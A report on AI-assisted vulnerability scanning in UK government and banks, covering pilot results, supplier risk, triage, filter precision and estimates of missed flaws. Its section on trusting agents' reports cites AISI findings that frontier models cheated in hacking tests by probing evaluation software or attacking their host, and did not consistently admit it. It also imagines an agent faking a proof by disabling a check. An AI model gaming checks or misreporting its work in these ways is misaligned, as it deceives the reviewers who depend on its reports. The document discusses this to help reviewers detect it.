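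Security specialists would call this untrusted input reaching a trusted process. A team may reasonably want to start a job by writing a comment, and the job needs keys to do its work. The mistake was to let anyone's comment start the job and to treat the comment's text as executable. The job also wasn't part of the service that the public uses, so a team that chose what to test from an inventory of only running services would have missed it.

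### From the pilot to Project Dromos

On 12 October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for artificial intelligence, told Parliament that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 repositories across 18 departments (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The programmes had also helped organisations detect advanced cyber threats. Narayan announced an urgent extension of the work to keep addressing weaknesses in the systems at highest risk.

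The figures received little attention until 1 December, when The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) presented them as new. The next day, Chapman's *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (2026) gave the programme's name as Project Dromos and put the cost of the extension at £24 million. It also mentions a flaw that could have let an outsider run malicious code on an unnamed government service. This may well be the GitHub flaw that the case study described in June.

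The 1,352 findings probably include the 407. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the press release that accompanied Narayan's statement, links to the June case study in its description of the two pilots' results. No official document shows the arithmetic, but if the 407 are included, the later work produced 945 findings.

What the second pilot did is less clear. According to the case study, a second phase would cover more departments, additional models, and closed code as well as public code. Narayan's statement and the press release don't mention closed code, and neither does Chapman. The second pilot may not have been that phase. Narayan also credits the pilots with helping to detect threats, so one of them may have looked for intruders rather than flaws in code. In that case, the other pilot found all 1,352 vulnerabilities. The public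 record therefore doesn't show that the British government has carried out its plan to scan its closed code with a frontier model.

Tokens will probably be a small part of the cost of the £24 million extension, since that sum would buy more than 1,800 months of scanning at the first pilot's rate. Chapman says the money is meant to speed up both searches and repairs and to cover more systems, but no public budget shows how it will be divided.

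Dromos is separate from Cyber Shield, a national defence system that the government announced in July. *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* (Asokan, 2026) describes a plan for AI agents to detect threats, look for flaws in old systems and coordinate repairs across the country.

### What the total leaves out

The government has published no breakdown of the 1,352 findings by severity or department, so nobody outside it can tell whether the results are alarming. The findings average about 2.5 per repository and 75 per department, but ten repositories might account for half of them. The total might consist of 1,300 outdated components that no attacker can reach and 52 dangerous flaws, or it might include several hundred dangerous flaws.

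The official wording also varies. Narayan said the pilots had helped to "find and address" vulnerabilities, while the Cabinet Office called them "potential" vulnerabilities in its press release. Addressing a flaw could mean patching it, putting a filter in front of it or deciding that it doesn't matter. Officials make their firmest claim only about critical flaws, saying that departments have remediated all of them.

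The totals also can't be used to compare departments with each other, or government with banks. A department with many findings may have poor code, or it may have scanned more code. These announcements don't name the 18 departments, so readers can't tell whether the scans covered the Department for Work and Pensions, which suffered an attack in late November.

### An outsider scans the same kind of code

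Because the code is public, other people can scan it too. In November the security company ControlPlane published the results of a scan by one of its researchers, Chris Nesbitt-Smith. Kobie reports that he used Anthropic's Claude Opus and Sonnet models on 349 codebases from 33 public bodies and found problems in two-thirds of them. Lojo (2026), in *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code*, reports more than 100 serious flaws.

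One of them was a credential for Microsoft Entra ID, which controls logins. The Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals, had left it in published code for 18 months. ControlPlane confirmed with a single request that the credential was active, and found that it gave access to all of the organisation's sites on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents. Searching for leaked credentials is routine for a tool like Gitleaks and doesn't require a frontier model.

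This casts doubt on the assumption that published code has already been checked thoroughly. It shows that serious flaws remained in public code after the government had announced more than a thousand fixes. It doesn't prove that the government's own sweep failed, because some of the 33 public bodies ControlPlane looked at may not have taken part in the pilots, and the two sets of repositories may hardly overlap. The number of flaws fixed is a poor measure of safety without an estimate of how many are left.

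Some organisations have responded to AI scanning by hiding their code. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, closed repositories, and the Government Digital Service then issued guidance that supports keeping public code open by default, according to OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026). Closing a repository keeps out attackers who haven't already copied it, but it also keeps out researchers like Nesbitt-Smith and doesn't fix the flaws.

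### How far the pilot supports its own lessons

The case study's main lesson is that the pipeline built around a model matters most. The best results came from teams that split the work into narrow tasks and gave the model one at a time. This is plausible, since a model that has to find, check, trace and rate a flaw in one go has many chances to go wrong. But the organisers didn't run a controlled comparison. The teams had different code, people and tools, and the case study doesn't give results for individual pipelines. A team might have reported more findings because its pipeline was better or because its code had more flaws.

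Anthropic's researchers found serious flaws in April with a short prompt and a simple ranking of the files, so a very strong model may need less structure than the models the British teams used. The case study doesn't specify which models produced most of the findings, so it can't show whether stronger models needed less structure.

Many frontier and near-frontier models scan code about equally well if the pipeline is good. The case study attributes this finding to research by the AI Security Institute and says the pilot confirmed it. ControlPlane's results also support it, since Nesbitt-Smith found many flaws with models from Anthropic's general range. Mythos Preview did far better than its predecessor in Anthropic's Firefox experiment, but that experiment tested how well models attack known flaws. Many models may be able to find a flaw, even though the best models are still better at turning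 one into an attack.

If this lesson is true, it is the most useful one for a department, because a team can start before it gets access to the best model. It would also limit the harm from interruptions such as the US order in June, which Muncaster noted could affect the hackathons.

The lesson about human review has better support. The teams saw for themselves, without needing a control group, that agents produced candidate findings far faster than people could check them, and that badly aimed runs wasted tokens on unimportant code. They also concluded that the best findings still relied heavily on people who could divide up the problem and supply the wider context. That conclusion is harder to judge, because every pipeline in the case study involved people. It may also soon be out of date, since models have improved a good deal since June.

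The pilot doesn't show that its review method would work on a larger scale. Each organisation averaged about 45 findings in the month, few enough for someone to read the code behind every one. A department with several thousand would have to trust the agents' filtering for most of them, and the case study doesn't report how often that filtering was wrong.

The government could test these lessons during the extension. It could run each of the three pipelines with two different models on 30 repositories whose flaws it already knows. Each of the six combinations would get the same budget, and the reviewers wouldn't know which one had produced a finding. The organisers could then count the known flaws each combination found, its false alarms and the hours spent checking its findings. If the pipeline's structure matters more than the model, the results should differ more between pipelines than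 between models. Even if each combination used as much money in tokens as the entire first pilot, the total would be £78,000, about 0.3% of the £24 million.

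## How banks scan their own and their suppliers' software

A bank can copy the British pipelines, but it can't start as quickly because it must first settle who may test what. The British teams worked on public code, while nearly all of a bank's own code is secret. Other companies own much of the software a bank runs, and a single payment may pass through a dozen programs that belong to different teams.

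### What a bank can test and what it must leave to others

| Part of the system | What the bank can test itself | What needs someone else |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own code | The source code, and a running copy with invented customers | Nothing, unless the bank lacks skilled testers |
| Mainframe programs | The source code, and the programs in a separate test area | Specialists who know the old system, often retired staff or contractors |
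| Purchased software on the bank's machines | Settings, connections and behaviour; the compiled program if the licence allows it | The supplier, for the source code |
| Software that a supplier runs as a service | The bank's own settings, accounts and connecting code | The supplier, for everything else |
| Links to payment networks | The bank's gateway, keys and checks on outgoing messages | The network's operator, for the network and its test service |

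A bank's own code is the simplest case because the bank can repair the flaws it finds. Anthropic reported in May that Claude Security customers had used an ordinary Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Repairs were faster than in open-source software, largely because the companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

Many banks keep their central ledger on a mainframe, a large computer built to process huge numbers of transactions. The ledger programs are written in COBOL, a language from 1959. Break-ins to such systems are rare, but Alenka Grealish, an analyst at the research firm Celent, argues in American Banker's *'Knock on wood'* that AI models like Mythos Preview can read COBOL and quickly work out how to attack it. Banks have published no test results that would confirm this.

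Reading the code is probably easier than testing it. The dangerous flaws in a ledger are likely to be gaps between programs, like the missing check in the invented payment service. For example, an overnight program might accept a file of payments that no earlier program has checked. To prove that this can happen, the bank has to run the programs in a test area, with someone present who knows what the file should contain. The team also has to confirm that the source code matches the version in use, since the two can come to differ over decades. Anthropic suggests that models could rebuild old code in memory-safe languages, which prevent most memory errors but would do little about an unchecked payment file.

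A bank often can't read the source code of software it buys, but it can still do *black-box testing*, which means sending requests to a program and studying the replies without seeing the code. Like a penetration test, this finds only flaws exposed by what the testers think to try, so a supplier with the source code has a better chance of finding flaws.

Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at the small American bank Bankwell, told American Banker in the spring that attackers can get into a bank mainly through its suppliers (the core processors that run its accounts, the digital banking providers and the loan platforms). He said conversations with them had barely started. In July, FIS (2026), one of the largest core processors, announced that it had joined Project Glasswing and was using Mythos 5 to scan its own systems, which clear payments and run core banking for thousands of institutions.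 It gave no results. Wong (2026) reports in *FIS rolls out monthly security patches as Mythos exposes hidden flaws* that by November the company was issuing security patches monthly and more than doubling its investment in cyber security. The scans therefore probably found flaws, but FIS's customers can't tell from this which products had them.

A bank without a strong AI model has to rely on suppliers that have one. ING, the largest Dutch bank, told S&P Global (2026) in May that it was working with suppliers in Glasswing to put compensating controls in place, and was reviewing its third-party software. Sumeet Chabria, who runs the consultancy ThoughtLinks, calls a supplier a liability if it can't show that it audits its code with frontier AI. Consultants benefit from such warnings, but a bank could reasonably write his test into its contracts. It can ask which versions the supplier scanned,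 with which model, and how many confirmed flaws remain unfixed.

Banks also separate duties, so the person who enters a large payment can't approve it, and the programmer who writes a change can't install it on the live system. An AI agent that could read all the code, log in to the payment service and install patches would have more power than the bank allows any employee. Scanning and testing should run under separate accounts, and a person from another team should approve any change.

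The rule makes a sweep harder, because the flaws that combine into an attack are often in different teams' software, and someone has to see all of them. A sensible compromise is to give a small group read-only access to everything. The group's list of findings then becomes one of the most sensitive documents in the bank and needs the same protection as the payment keys.

### Building a method before looking for bugs

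The short prompt that Anthropic's researchers used in April was enough for one program at a time, but companies with large systems of their own needed to prepare more.

CrowdStrike, a security company and Glasswing launch partner, had to prepare before it could use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for bugs. Adam Meyers, who leads its work against hackers, told Reuters in *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) that his team had spent "a solid entire weekend" working out how to use the model, and had to build "a whole methodology" and a set of tools around it. These were specialists who already had test machines and experience of attacks. A bank's team would also have to find the repositories, get permission from their owners and build working copies of systems that may never have run outside production.

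Banks can now start some of that work from existing tools. In May Anthropic offered qualifying security teams the tools that it and its partners had used. One maps a body of code, starts separate agents to scan its parts, sorts the findings and writes reports. Another identifies the likely targets of an attack so that the model can focus on them. Cisco, one of the partners, published a specification for building a similar system. The bank still has to supply knowledge of its own operations, such as the fact that the file arriving at two in the morning contains the next day's wages.

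### What banks have said on the record

In April several bank chiefs told investors that they had access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Jamie Dimon said JPMorganChase was testing it and that it "does create additional vulnerabilities", presumably meaning that it reveals them. In Constellation Research's *JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs on Anthropic's Mythos, AI cyber risks*, he says that banks are rather well protected but that not everything they rely on is. David Solomon said Goldman Sachs was working with Anthropic and all its security suppliers. Ted Pick said Morgan Stanley was looking for improvements in different parts of its infrastructure. BNY confirmed that it had access too. None of them said how many flaws the model had found, though they would be unlikely to disclose that on a call with investors.

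Bank of America has disclosed the most. Bloomberg's *BofA’s Moynihan Joins Bank CEOs Warning About Mythos AI Risks* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, describing "a big change in the amount of work" in July. He gave figures to CNBC on 14 October, and Slashdot's *Bank of America Hired 1,000 Contractors to Patch Software Flaws* (2026) reproduces them. The bank hired 1,000 contractors in the second quarter to help the 3,000 people already working on patching, and it still had them in October. The work covered suppliers' code as well as the bank's own, but it isn't clear whether the bank searched the suppliers' code itself or mainly installed their patches.

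Moynihan said only that 3,000 people already worked in the area, but PYMNTS's *Bank of America Deploys 4,000 Workers to Patch Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes all 4,000 people as working on flaws that AI found. He put the third-quarter cost at a "couple hundred million plus", but that sum includes work on money-laundering rules, for which the bank had just received heavy penalties. According to CBINEWS's *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (2026), a Chinese trade report, he didn't give separate figures for the two and expects the cost to fall over time.

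Even so, people cost a large bank more than tokens do. Suppose a bank has 100 million lines of code at ten tokens a line, and its agents read each line 50 times and write one token for every ten they read. At the list price of Mythos Preview, this would cost about $1.9 million. A thousand contractors who each work 500 hours a quarter at $100 an hour would cost $50 million. All these numbers except the token price are invented, but together they would have to be off by a factor of more than 25 for tokens to cost more than people.

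The model's price may be less of a barrier to small banks than Reuters' reporting in May suggested. On the same assumptions, a small bank with two million lines of its own code would pay $37,500, even though the model cost five times as much as Anthropic's best public model at the time. One of Reuters' sources said small banks also lack the processing power. The model runs on Anthropic's or a cloud provider's machines, so the source may have meant the computers needed for test copies. A shortage of people who can run the tests and check the results seems a more serious obstacle than price or processing power.

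### What unnamed sources have described

Most of what is publicly known about the flaws comes from unnamed Reuters sources. One with knowledge of the findings said in May that Mythos Preview was uncovering several hundred to thousands of flaws ranked low to moderate, and that banks had to fix some in days rather than the weeks they might once have taken. Reuters doesn't specify whether the number refers to one bank or several, and the remark doesn't rule out more serious flaws.

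Banks may have been more pessimistic in private than on their investor calls. Alexandra Mousavizadeh, who runs the research firm Evident, told American Banker that big banks had talked about needing a year to make the necessary updates. Her account is second-hand, and she did not name the banks.

In a progress report published ten days after the Reuters report, Anthropic said that most of the roughly 50 Glasswing partners had each found hundreds of flaws of high or critical severity, and that together they had found more than 10,000. This sounds much worse than what Reuters reported, but most partners make software or run internet services, and Anthropic didn't give separate figures for banks. Its one example from a bank concerned payment fraud rather than code: the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had taken over a customer's email account.

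Differences in how flaws are rated may also explain part of the gap. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck compared severity ratings in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software. Of the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If some partners adopted Claude's ratings, their totals are probably too high.

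Outsiders can make that comparison only because the ledger is public. By November, Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings in open-source code, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). No bank publishes anything similar. The closest available figure for a company's private systems comes from Anthropic, which had fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues by the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). An "issue" may be as minor as an overly permissive setting, but the total makes it quite plausible that one large bank has thousands of minor flaws.

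Another of Reuters' sources expected banks to test continually from now on. Continual testing makes sense because programmers change the code every day, suppliers send new versions, and a new model can find flaws the last one missed. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. By June, many Glasswing partners were also checking new code before release, which should leave fewer flaws for later tests to find. Banks can do the same with purchased software by testing each new version before putting it into service, a precaution Dimon stressed in April.

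### How three minor flaws open a route to payment data

Several of Reuters' sources said the model was very good at combining lower-risk flaws into a high-risk one. This matters more in a bank than in a single program because a bank has so many connected systems. Here is an invented example with three flaws, each handled by a different team.

| Flaw | What an attacker needs first | What the attacker gains | Why it was rated low |
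|---|---|---|---|
| The customer portal's invoice preview opens any address that a customer types in | An ordinary customer login | Requests that come from the portal's own server | Internal services should turn strangers away |
| An internal reporting service answers the portal's server without asking which user is behind the request | A way to send requests from that server | Any record that the service's account can read | Outsiders can't reach the service |
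| A permissions file lets the service's account read every payment, though it needs only branch totals | A way to make the service look up records | All customers' payment data | The service normally asks only for totals |

Each team has a fair reason for its rating, but that reason depends on a safeguard that another team has failed to provide. A customer who enters the reporting service's internal address in the preview can read other people's payments. A scan of only the portal's repository would find the first flaw and probably rate it low as well.

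Trying every combination is impractical because 1,000 minor flaws can form about 166 million groups of three. If the team records what each flaw requires and what it provides, as in the second and third columns of the table, a program can start from an ordinary customer login and follow only the flaws that an attacker could use next. A model can then examine the few routes that end at payment data, and testers can try them on a copy of the system.

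Fixing any of the three flaws would block this route, but the one in the permissions file is the best one to fix first. Changing one line there would limit the account to branch totals. An attacker could still get through the portal and the reporting service but would find no payments. The change would also protect the payments from a dishonest employee or an intruder who reaches the reporting service some other way, which fixing the portal would not do. Fixing the reporting service would be sound, but every program that calls it would first have to start identifying its users.

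Before making the change, the bank should check the logs to see whether any legitimate report needs individual payments. Afterwards, it should retry the whole route on the copy and look for other accounts with the same excessive permission. The flaws in the portal and the service stay on the repair list because either could form part of another route.

### Little is public about US agencies' own systems

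The US Treasury, which warned the banks in April, has a lot of critical software of its own because it collects federal taxes and makes most federal payments. It has not published a comparable account to the British case study of scanning its software, with the numbers of repositories, findings and repairs.

More is publicly known about contacts with officials than about test results. Anthropic reported in April that it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, and offered to work with federal, state and local government. That doesn't show that any agency scanned its own code. In May a senior bank regulator told Reuters anonymously that the model was as powerful as expected and very quick to connect separate weaknesses. The regulator may have learned this from a test at their own agency or from the banks.

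Agencies have good reason to keep the details of unrepaired flaws secret. Totals are less sensitive, and those that Britain published gave attackers very little useful information. The US government has not published even totals, so Americans can't tell whether the agencies that hold their tax records have searched their own code, or have found flaws and not disclosed them.

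## Checking the findings and estimating what was missed

Even if a US agency published its totals, readers would still need to know how many findings were real and how many flaws the search missed. Any sweep produces both *false alarms* and *missed flaws*. A false alarm is a finding that turns out to be wrong or harmless, and it takes reviewers time to rule out. A missed flaw creates no work at first because nobody knows about it, but it stays open to attackers.

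Two fractions measure these errors. *Precision* is the share of findings that are real. *Recall* is the share of the code's flaws that the search finds. Suppose a program contains 40 flaws and a search produces 50 findings, 20 of them real. Its precision is 20/50, or 40%, and its recall is 20/40, or 50%. A bank can work out precision by checking its findings, but recall is harder to work out because the bank doesn't know how many flaws the search missed.

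### How strictly to filter

Suppose a bank's sweep produces 2,000 findings, of which 300 are real. Checking them all at two hours each would take 4,000 hours. The bank can first run a filter, such as a second model that reads each finding and rejects the weak ones. If the filter keeps 90% of the real findings and 10% of the false ones, reviewers receive 270 real findings and 170 false ones. Checking these 440 findings would take 880 hours, and the share that are real would rise from 15% to 61%, but the filter would also reject 30 real flaws.

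The value of that exchange depends on how many findings the team can check. The table shows how many real flaws the reviewers would confirm if they took findings in random order. The stricter filter keeps 60% of the real findings and 2% of the false ones, leaving 214 findings to review.

| Findings the team can check | No filter | First filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | 123 | 168 |
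| 440 | 66 | 270 | 180 |
| 2,000 | 300 | 270 | 180 |

A team that can check only 200 findings should use the stricter filter. It discards 120 real flaws, but the team would never have reached most of them. A team that can check 440 does much better with the first filter. Only a team that can check more than 1,800 does best with no filter.

The bank should keep the rejected findings and read a random sample of them. In the example, the first filter rejects 1,560 findings, of which 30 are real, so a sample of 100 should contain about two real flaws. If it contains ten, the filter is probably discarding about 150 real flaws. The bank can also skip the filter for its most important code, such as code that moves money, and have people check every finding there.

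Filters can remove more false alarms than this. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) is a study at the Chinese technology company Tencent of AI filters for warnings from conventional code scanners. It reports that the best techniques removed 94–98% of the false alarms. In the example, that would leave between 34 and 102 false findings, compared with 170 after the first filter. A bank would also need to know how many real flaws in its own code such a filter would wrongly discard.

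### Triage in five steps

The filter only selects which findings people review. Reviewers then check each one in five steps, and the early steps remove findings that would waste effort later.

The reviewer first *reproduces the flaw*, which means making it happen again on a clean copy of the system. If the test payment from another invented customer's account goes through there, the payment flaw is real.

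Failing to reproduce a flaw proves less than reproducing it. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for automatic flaw-finding systems that ended in August 2025. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final and found that one flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tried it once discarded a correct finding.

The final also tested how well the systems judged other people's reports of flaws. The organisers sent out 13 reports, five of them false. Two systems that relied mainly on a model's opinion judged all 13 and got ten and nine right. Systems that looked for a matching crash could not show that a report was false, so they answered less often. One judged only one report and got it right. Another judged eight but matched crashes to two of the false reports. A reviewer who has a matching crash should therefore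 also confirm that it comes from the flaw in the report.

The second step is to check whether an outsider can reach the flaw, by tracing the route from their input to the faulty line. A reviewer would have been right to give the flaw in the payment function a low priority until the supplier opened that function to mobile apps. Reviewers should therefore record why a flaw is unreachable, so that somebody checks it again when the connections change.

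Next, the reviewer looks for *compensating controls*, such as the filter in front of the payment service, and tests them. A documented control may be switched off or may not cover this case. A working control makes the repair less urgent, but the finding should stay open because the flaw becomes dangerous again if anyone removes the control.

The reviewer now knows what an attacker needs and what stands in the way, and can *rate severity*. The model's own rating is a poor substitute. In May, Anthropic reported that people, mostly at outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real but only 1,094 to be high or critical, so the model had overrated almost a third of the real ones.

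The last step is to *merge duplicates*. One scan may report the payment flaw through the mobile app and another through the branch software, even though adding one line of code fixes both. Duplicates can make a sweep look more productive than it was. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered three of its published totals in November, mainly because many findings it had reported to software maintainers duplicated its other findings.

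Merging similar findings too readily hides flaws. In the DARPA final, one large function contained five separate memory errors that differed only by line number, and some systems treated them as one. A simple way to check whether two findings are separate flaws is to fix one as narrowly as possible and then rerun the demonstration of the other. If the demonstration still works, there are two flaws. It can still make sense to repair similar flaws together, and some competing systems fixed all five after recognising the pattern.

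A program can merge exact copies before anyone tries to reproduce them. The rest have to wait until a reviewer understands the cause.

### Whether to believe the agent's own report

An agent that reports a flaw usually also describes how it confirmed the flaw. Research by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives reviewers good reason to check that description. AISI gave models hacking exercises in which they had to find a hidden string of characters while following certain rules. It then used another model to search their actions for cheating, which it defines as breaking the rules or leaving the task's scope to reach the goal by a shortcut.

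AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested cheated or tried to in some runs. Some searched the internet for solutions, and some attacked the machine they were running on or probed the evaluation software for the answer. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates from 7.8% of 475 runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The real rates may be higher, because the model used to detect cheating could have missed some cases.

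When the researchers later asked the models about their cheating, they didn't consistently acknowledge it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the shortcut. AISI doesn't conclude that the models meant to deceive anyone, since some may have misunderstood the rules. It found no clear relation between a model's ability and how often it cheated, so a bank can't assume that a more capable model will cheat less.

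These exercises tested hacking skill and were separate from the government's scans of its own code. An agent that only reads code has fewer shortcuts, but one told to prove a flaw is in much the same position as the models in the exercises. It might "prove" the payment flaw by using an administrator's account that is allowed to make any payment, or by switching off a check in the test copy. The payment would go through and the report would look convincing.

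The person who reproduces the flaw should use a fresh copy and an ordinary customer's account, and compare the agent's description with the recorded commands. If the agent reports finding nothing, a reviewer should check the logs to confirm that it opened the files it was supposed to examine. AISI also has people read its test records before it publishes results on what models can do.

### Measured error rates

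*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements on real code. It tested how well several tools, including two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, could find 265 known flaws of eight types in real programs. The table combines the results for all eight types.

| Tool | Known flaws found (recall) | Warnings that matched a known flaw (precision) |
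|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 192 of 265 (72%) | 192 of 626 (31%) |
| Codex, with GPT-5.4 | 165 of 265 (62%) | 165 of 355 (46%) |
| CodeQL, a conventional scanner | 37 of 265 (14%) | 37 of 1,352 (3%) |

The agents were far better than the scanner, but they still missed between a quarter and two-fifths of the flaws. The precision figures are probably somewhat too low, because the researchers counted a warning as false if it didn't match a known flaw, and a few of those warnings may have pointed to real, previously unknown flaws. Both models are also weaker than the best ones available in December 2026.

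The researchers then ran the tools on current versions of 24 open-source projects and modules, whose flaws were not known in advance. Codex gave 44 warnings, about 20% of them false, while Claude Code gave 131, about 79% of them false. But Codex did most of the judging, including for its own warnings. People checked 621 of its verdicts and agreed with 94%, though a model's verdicts may still be biased in favor of its own warnings.

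Many of the misses occurred because the agents overlooked functions written specifically for a project. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, both agents searched for functions that reserve memory but overlooked the project's own, so they missed a memory leak. When the researchers supplied a list of such functions, recall on memory leaks rose from 68% to 90% for Codex and from 80% to 96% for Claude Code. A bank could similarly tell the model which of the bank's functions checks who owns an account.

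Anthropic's figures look much better. By 2 November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of its models' findings in open-source software and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%), according to Anthropic (2026). This rate can't be applied to all 37,966 findings because the reviewed sample wasn't random. Anthropic gives priority to findings that look serious. The confirmed findings also include flaws that somebody had already reported and real bugs that the maintainers (the people who look after a program) are unlikely to fix.

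Garrity doubted an earlier version of the figure, 91.4%, partly because Anthropic's public ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. That is weak evidence of false alarms, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and files it again. Garrity also noted that in 18 cases the maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Reviewers at a bank with a backlog should therefore check the newest version of a program before investigating an old finding.

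The experience of curl, a data-transfer tool with over 20 billion installations, helps to explain why maintainers complain despite such a high rate. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a report in May of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from a Mythos scan. Stenberg writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that his team spent several hours on them and accepted one. Another was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described.

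In November a free Anthropic scanning service sent the project 45 more claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the team accepted five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, but only 11% described what the maintainers considered a vulnerability. A security firm that counts every real bug could therefore report a precision near 91%, while a maintainer who counts only bugs that endanger users would report 11%. A bank should decide which of these it is counting before it compares its precision with anyone else's. Curl is also an unusual case because people have tested it heavily for years, the service rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity,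 and the project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

High precision alone doesn't make the work of handling reports manageable. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Willy Tarreau on the reports reaching the Linux kernel's security list in April. About two years earlier, the list had received two or three a week. By 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day. Most were correct, and the maintainers had to bring in more people to deal with them.

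### A low count doesn't mean that few flaws remain

Fifty confirmed flaws might be 50 out of 55 or 50 out of 500, and the count alone can't show which.

Stenberg concluded from the single flaw in May that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing. He pointed out that other AI tools had already led to 200–300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, leaving fewer easy ones to find. The May result did not mean that curl was nearly free of flaws, and Stenberg expected more to turn up. The next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, at most one of which could have come from the Mythos scan, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. The project fixed 22 more in October, as announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026), and by November it had confirmed 81 in the year so far.

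### Planting known flaws

Testers can estimate what a search misses by planting flaws and counting how many it finds. Suppose a bank plants 20 flaws in a copy of its code and the search finds 14 of them. That suggests the search finds about 70% of flaws. If it finds 35 real flaws as well, the estimated total of real flaws is 35/0.7, or 50, so it missed about 15.

With only 20 planted flaws, this estimate is rough. Finding 14 of them is compatible with a true recall from about 46% to 88%, which would put the total between 40 and 77. The estimate also assumes that the planted flaws are about as hard to find as the real ones. A programmer given an afternoon to plant 20 flaws will probably choose obvious ones, and the bank will then overestimate how well its search works.

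The bank can make the test fairer by planting the kinds of mistakes its programmers have made before. It should remove the repository's change history, which would show the model the recent changes, and hide the list of planted flaws from the people who run the scan and review the results. If the planted flaws go through triage with everything else, the bank also learns how many real flaws its filter and reviewers discard. Afterwards it should delete the copy so that no planted flaw reaches the live service.

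DARPA used this method on a large scale in the AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered systems that ran for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted most of the 63 flaws in real open-source programs. They based these on old flaws but wrote them from scratch, so that a model couldn't reproduce the answer from its training data. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%.

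The 86% is the combined recall of seven systems, so a bank that runs only one of them should expect lower recall. Many of the flaws were fairly easy to find. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary fuzzing, given enough computing power and the right starting points, could find 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java programs. Recall can differ greatly between kinds of code, so a bank should plant the kinds of flaws that worry it most. The AI systems' main achievement was finding 22 flaws that fuzzing couldn't.

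Some misses had little to do with how well the systems could analyze code. Several systems stopped working partway through the final, and one very large program used up their disk space or memory. The researchers estimate that a system applying basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. In another program, a shallow flaw kept stopping the search before it could reach deeper ones, so it is worth scanning again after repairs. The count of patches also calls for some caution, because when Zhang and colleagues tried a general coding agent on the same flaws, human reviewers found that 20 of the 53 repairs that passed automatic tests were wrong.

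Models need much less preparation than they did in August 2025. The systems competing in the final relied on ready-made programs that fed test inputs to the software, and the organisers didn't score five projects that lacked them. By April 2026, Mythos Preview could find serious flaws from a paragraph of instructions. The systems in the final found 25 real, previously unknown flaws, while outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings for Anthropic by November. But Anthropic searched far more code for far longer, so these numbers don't measure how much recall has improved.

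### Comparing two independent searches

The other method, which needs no planted flaws, is to have two teams search the same code separately and compare their lists. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark some, release them, and count how many of the next catch carry a mark.

Suppose the first search finds *n*₁ real flaws, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* flaws are on both lists. If the searches are independent, the second should find the same share of the first search's flaws as it finds of all the flaws. With *N* for the unknown total, this means that *m*/*n*₁ = *n*₂/*N*, and therefore:

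*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

If two searches find 60 and 50 flaws, with 30 in common, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30, or 100. Together they found 60 + 50 − 30, or 80 different flaws, so about 20 remain unfound.

The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the two models find flaws independently. Models that learned from similar code will tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. Their lists will then overlap too much, which makes *m* too large and, because *m* is the denominator, the estimate too low. The table compares two cases in which the true total is 100.

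| | Independent searches | Two similar models |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the first search | 60 | 60 |
| Found by the second search | 50 | 50 |
| On both lists | 30 | 45 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 67 |
| Different flaws found | 80 | 65 |
| Estimated to remain | 20 | 2 |
| Actually remaining | 20 | 35 |

The bank with two similar models would believe it was almost finished when more than a third of the flaws were still there.

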